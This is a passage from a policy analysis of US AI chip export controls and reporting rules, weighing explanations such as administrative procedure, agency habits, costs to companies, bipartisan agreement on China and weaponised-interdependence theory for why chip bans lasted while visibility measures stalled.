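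Six explanations for this imbalance are worth testing. Agreement about China seems to explain the most, because it helps account for both which measures officials adopted first and which survived a change of president.

### Rules that skip the comment period

An export rule can become binding on the day BIS publishes it. The U.S. Code exempts export control functions from the usual duty to propose a rule and take comments, and from the provisions under which companies normally challenge an agency in court. The President must notify two congressional committees in advance and explain the change, but the committees need not approve it.

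The previous export law, in the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review*, contained the same exemption but encouraged more consultation by stating that export rules should be "issued in proposed form" where practicable. The corresponding section of the 2018 law omits that statement.

The Bureau of Industry and Security used this freedom for the October 2023 chip rule and again for its December 2024 package on memory and equipment. But the reporting duties and the cloud checks were still only proposals when President Trump returned to office, so his officials could stop them by not finalizing them.

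However, BIS had time to finish at least one of the two. It published the cloud proposal 357 days before the change of president and had nearly nine months left after comments closed. It could also collect information without a new rule, and could presumably have repeated its mandatory January 2024 survey each year.

The diffusion framework is the clearest case against the procedural explanation. It had already taken legal effect when BIS abandoned it, but this gave it no more protection than a draft would have had. BIS could also have used the exemption to repeal the framework without a comment period, yet it took 18 months to repeal it.

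Procedure is therefore a better explanation of how quickly BIS could impose a rule than of which rules lasted. Whether a rule lasted may depend more on whether companies had already adapted to it. By January 2025 exporters had been obeying the first chip ban for over two years, and Nvidia had designed products around it. No company had yet reorganized its business around the framework's caps, which made them easier to drop.

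### An export agency with export tools

BIS issued or proposed most of the federal measures in the table, and it usually deals with a problem by requiring a license. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues that compute controls persist because they suit the way export control already works. Officials can write a threshold for chips, license shipments that exceed it and audit the data centers that receive them. They have no comparable routine for judging whether someone intends to use a model as a weapon.

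The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relied on export authorizations even when it wanted to spread AI. When it created an approval for trusted data center operators in October 2024, it cited better access to health care and education, but the approval was still another way to get permission to receive controlled goods.

But BIS also proposed the two largest federal visibility measures. The notice on quarterly reports came from its Office of Strategic Industries and Economic Security and relied on the Defense Production Act rather than export law. BIS therefore had an office and a legal power suited to collecting information, but after January 2025 the president did not want the reports.

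The license for data centers serving Chinese companies also fits this explanation badly. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote that rule. BIS's habits had held enforcement back, because its view that renting computing power was not an export left a gap in the chip bans for four years.

The EU, by contrast, gave its AI Office the job of supervising AI models, and the office soon began asking developers for documents. An agency with a different job produced a different kind of policy. But European lawmakers had already decided to regulate AI models when they gave the office its powers, so the choice of agency may be more a result of their priorities than a cause of the policy.

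### Who paid for each measure

Foreign buyers, who have little influence in Congress, bore much of the burden of the chip bans. Reporting duties and customer checks would have fallen on American developers and cloud companies, which could lobby against these requirements.

The diffusion framework shows how effective complaints from American companies could be. Seven Republican senators urged the Commerce Department to withdraw it in April 2025, citing "burdensome constraints on US companies", according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). A month later, BIS criticized the framework in similar terms, calling it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic". The licenses BIS introduced for five countries in November 2026 exempt American-owned buyers, which also suggests that officials were trying to protect American companies.

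The difficulty is that the bans cost American companies far more than reporting would have. BIS estimated that the quarterly reports would take 5,000 hours a year. At an illustrative $200 an hour, that comes to

5,000 × $200 = $1 million

for all companies together. Nvidia recorded a charge of $4.5 billion when it lost permission to sell the H20 freely, which is 4,500 times as much. Even if BIS had underestimated the work tenfold, the ratio would be 450. Nvidia opposed the bans, and toolmakers lost Chinese business too, but the restrictions went ahead. None of the leading AI developers that commented on the reporting rule objected to mandatory reports as such, and that rule stalled.

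The number of companies affected may have mattered more than the total cost. The cloud proposal would have covered every American company that rented out servers, as well as customers who only wanted a free trial. The chip bans mainly hurt a few very large companies.

Costs to American companies explain later concessions better than they explain the original choice of measures. Nvidia could not prevent the bans, but in 2025 it regained permission to sell first the H20 and then the H200. The government also gained a share of the revenue, so it had its own financial reason to allow the sales.

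### Agreement about China

Democrats and Republicans disagreed about whether to regulate American AI companies, but most of them wanted to limit China's access to advanced chips. The Biden administration imposed export bans, and the Trump administration kept most of them. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act with 22 votes against. Morrison Foerster sees a clear long-term trend of BIS expanding its controls on advanced computing since October 2022, "albeit in fits and starts".

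What happened to the diffusion framework supports this explanation. The administration dropped the caps on countries such as Poland and India but kept the older license requirement for subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) describes that requirement as "fully in force".

The 2024 federal proposal on cloud computing covered all foreign customers and stalled, while the 2026 federal rule, which concentrated on customers from China and the other embargoed countries, took effect immediately.

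This comparison is imperfect because the 2026 rule also had the procedural advantage of being an export control, and it followed a scandal. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. But the scandal became a political problem in large part because of Megaspeed's business with Chinese companies.

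Officials agreed on the rivalry but not on how to respond to it. Some wanted to deny China chips, while others thought selling it slightly older ones would keep its companies dependent on Nvidia. The administration was also willing to trade restrictions for concessions. When it suspended the affiliates rule, China paused its rare earth controls and promised general licenses for exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025).

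Gupta and Reddie blame such reversals on a missing definition. They argue that Washington never specified what it meant by the "weaponization" of AI, so nobody had to show that a concession was safe, and debate shifted from preventing harm to bargaining over industrial advantage. This is persuasive about the H200, since the administration attached a revenue share and a sales quota to a chip it had treated as too dangerous to sell. It is less persuasive about the original bans, because BIS named military modernization, weapons of mass destruction and surveillance as its concerns, even if it did not define a test for any of them.

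Rivalry with China also cannot fully explain why the reporting rule failed, because BIS had cited rivalry as one reason for the rule. In its 2024 Federal Register notice, BIS argued that American weapons makers would need advanced AI models to remain internationally competitive, and that officials needed information to decide whether to stimulate the models' development. These arguments could have appealed to the new administration, but the rule came from a Biden order on AI safety that President Trump had campaigned against and quickly revoked. Part of the explanation is therefore partisan, since the parties agreed about denying chips to China but disagreed about supervising AI companies at home.

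### Watching a network and cutting it off

Political scientists had a theory of this kind of power before the chip bans began. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, observe that global networks tend to develop hubs. Businesses prefer the service that everyone else uses, so a few companies come to handle much of the world's traffic. A government with authority over a hub can use it to gather information about its adversaries and to cut them off, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect and the chokepoint effect.

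A government needs both a hub on its territory and the laws and agencies that let it give orders to the hub. Those laws and agencies may permit one use but not the other. Farrell and Newman illustrate this with two networks.

The first is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries messages between banks. By 2016 it served about 11,000 financial institutions. In 1992 an international anti-money-laundering body asked for access to its records, and SWIFT refused, arguing that such requests should go to the banks. The United States later obtained SWIFT data and, with European help, could have banks excluded from the network. On the internet, by contrast, the US government could make American companies hand over information, but it had no domestic institutions for cutting other countries off.

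US policy on compute is nearly the reverse of US policy on the internet. The government has cut China off from many chips but collects little information about how anyone uses them. Farrell and Newman's theory explains the restrictions well. Nvidia, TSMC and ASML are hubs, and US export law applies to all three to some degree. Because the hubs are in several countries, Washington needed Dutch and Japanese cooperation, as the theory would predict.

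Chipmakers are useful for cutting buyers off but much less useful for monitoring them, partly because they sell each chip only once. After the sale, Nvidia may not know where a chip is or how it is being used. SWIFT's records, by contrast, stay current because banks use the network every time they send a message.

Cloud companies are better placed to monitor their customers because they deal with them continuously. Farrell and Newman counted these companies among the internet's central hubs in 2019. They also noted that domestic institutions are hard to change, partly because people fear a government will use new powers against its own citizens. This fits the American debate, in which opponents called the reporting rule an abuse of emergency powers and companies worried about what officials would do with their secrets.

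Still, the theory does not explain why BIS surveyed developers once and then stopped. The legal power to collect the information predates the survey and still exists. The theory is mainly about what a government can do to foreigners through a network, and the missing reports concern American companies in the United States.

This explanation also fits Europe poorly. The EU has few of the companies that design AI chips or rent out large clusters, yet it has the most extensive reporting duties. It can impose them because AI developers want to sell to Europeans. Farrell and Newman treat this kind of market power as separate from control over hubs, so their theory allows for it but does not explain why the EU used it to gain visibility.

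The chip bans also show that monitoring access and cutting it off are harder to separate for compute than the theory suggests. When SWIFT disconnects a bank, it can see immediately whether the bank has stopped sending messages, but BIS can forbid a chip sale and still not know whether the chips reached China through Malaysia.

### Information that officials expected to get anyway

Officials may have neglected reporting systems because they thought they could get information in other ways. They receive license applications, and they can question companies directly, as they did with Nvidia in the Megaspeed case. President Trump's June 2026 order likewise relies on developers to volunteer access to their models.

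This is an inference from what officials did, since they do not appear to have given it as a reason for dropping the reports. In 2024 BIS argued the opposite. It was receiving license applications, foundries were already supposed to watch for suspicious orders, and it had just completed a survey, but it wrote that it still needed an "ongoing assessment" of the AI industry to have accurate and current information.

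The Megaspeed case also shows the limits of asking companies for information only when problems arise, since Nvidia was still looking for missing chips the year after the inquiry began. Requiring regular reports might have revealed the problem sooner, although a company that wanted to hide chips could have filed false ones.

A domestic reporting system would also have missed some training runs. *GPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for automated policy analysis, includes a worked example in which the law requires domestic cloud companies to report large training runs, but a developer rents chips from a foreign company and the government never learns of the run. Export licenses could cover some of those foreign data centers, but domestic reports would still be useful for covering clusters at home, so licensing is a poor reason to do without them.

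### Whether the emphasis on enforcement was right

Some defenders of the bans would not regard the imbalance as a failure. They would say it was sensible to restrict chips before working out the reporting, partly because a government can introduce a reporting duty later and ask about past training runs, but cannot easily recover a chip once a buyer in China has it. BIS gave much the same reason for not delaying the 2022 controls.

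Defenders can also argue that information is of little use without the power to act on it. *GPS-Bench* gives another worked example, in which a law requires developers to report serious incidents. A developer reports that its system is causing harm but keeps it running, and the authority has no power to stop it. *GPS-Bench* concludes that "visibility is not authority". The reporting duties of the 2023 order had the same weakness, since officials could have learned of a dangerous training run without being able to halt it.

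Both arguments are reasonable, but they are better reasons to start with enforcement than to neglect visibility for four years. BIS could have kept surveying American developers while it restricted sales to China, because the two tasks used different offices and laws. Knowing about a danger can also lead to action even when the agency that learns of it has no power to intervene, because Congress can pass a law and other agencies can use their own powers.

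The bans have suffered from a lack of information. BIS can visit only a small share of buyers, and hundreds of thousands of chips probably reached China. Many of the lawmakers who want stricter controls now support location checks for exported chips. If Congress passes them, these checks would give enforcers visibility that the bans have needed from the beginning.

Gupta and Reddie criticize the emphasis on compute for a different reason. Many dangerous military uses of AI, they argue, need little of it. Ukraine's armed forces, for example, use models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on hardware roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200. In another case, a model trained on a Chinese dataset identifies radar and missile parts on American and allied destroyers. Chip bans would not stop such projects, and a reporting threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations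 would not reveal them.

They also cite DeepSeek's R1 as a leading model that a Chinese company trained on chips that complied with export controls. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, which it trained on H800s, and those chips were legal to sell to China only until BIS revised its threshold. This example is weaker because it shows that the 2022 rule was easy to get around, but not that a better rule would make no difference.

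Gupta and Reddie propose that officials test models for dangerous abilities with regularly updated benchmarks and use the results to set export and disclosure rules. This would measure the danger more directly than counting chips does. But testers need access to the models, and if developers share them only voluntarily, the government may not see the ones that matter most. Officials would also need to know which developers to ask. For the largest models, records of who has the computing power to train them would be a practical place to start.
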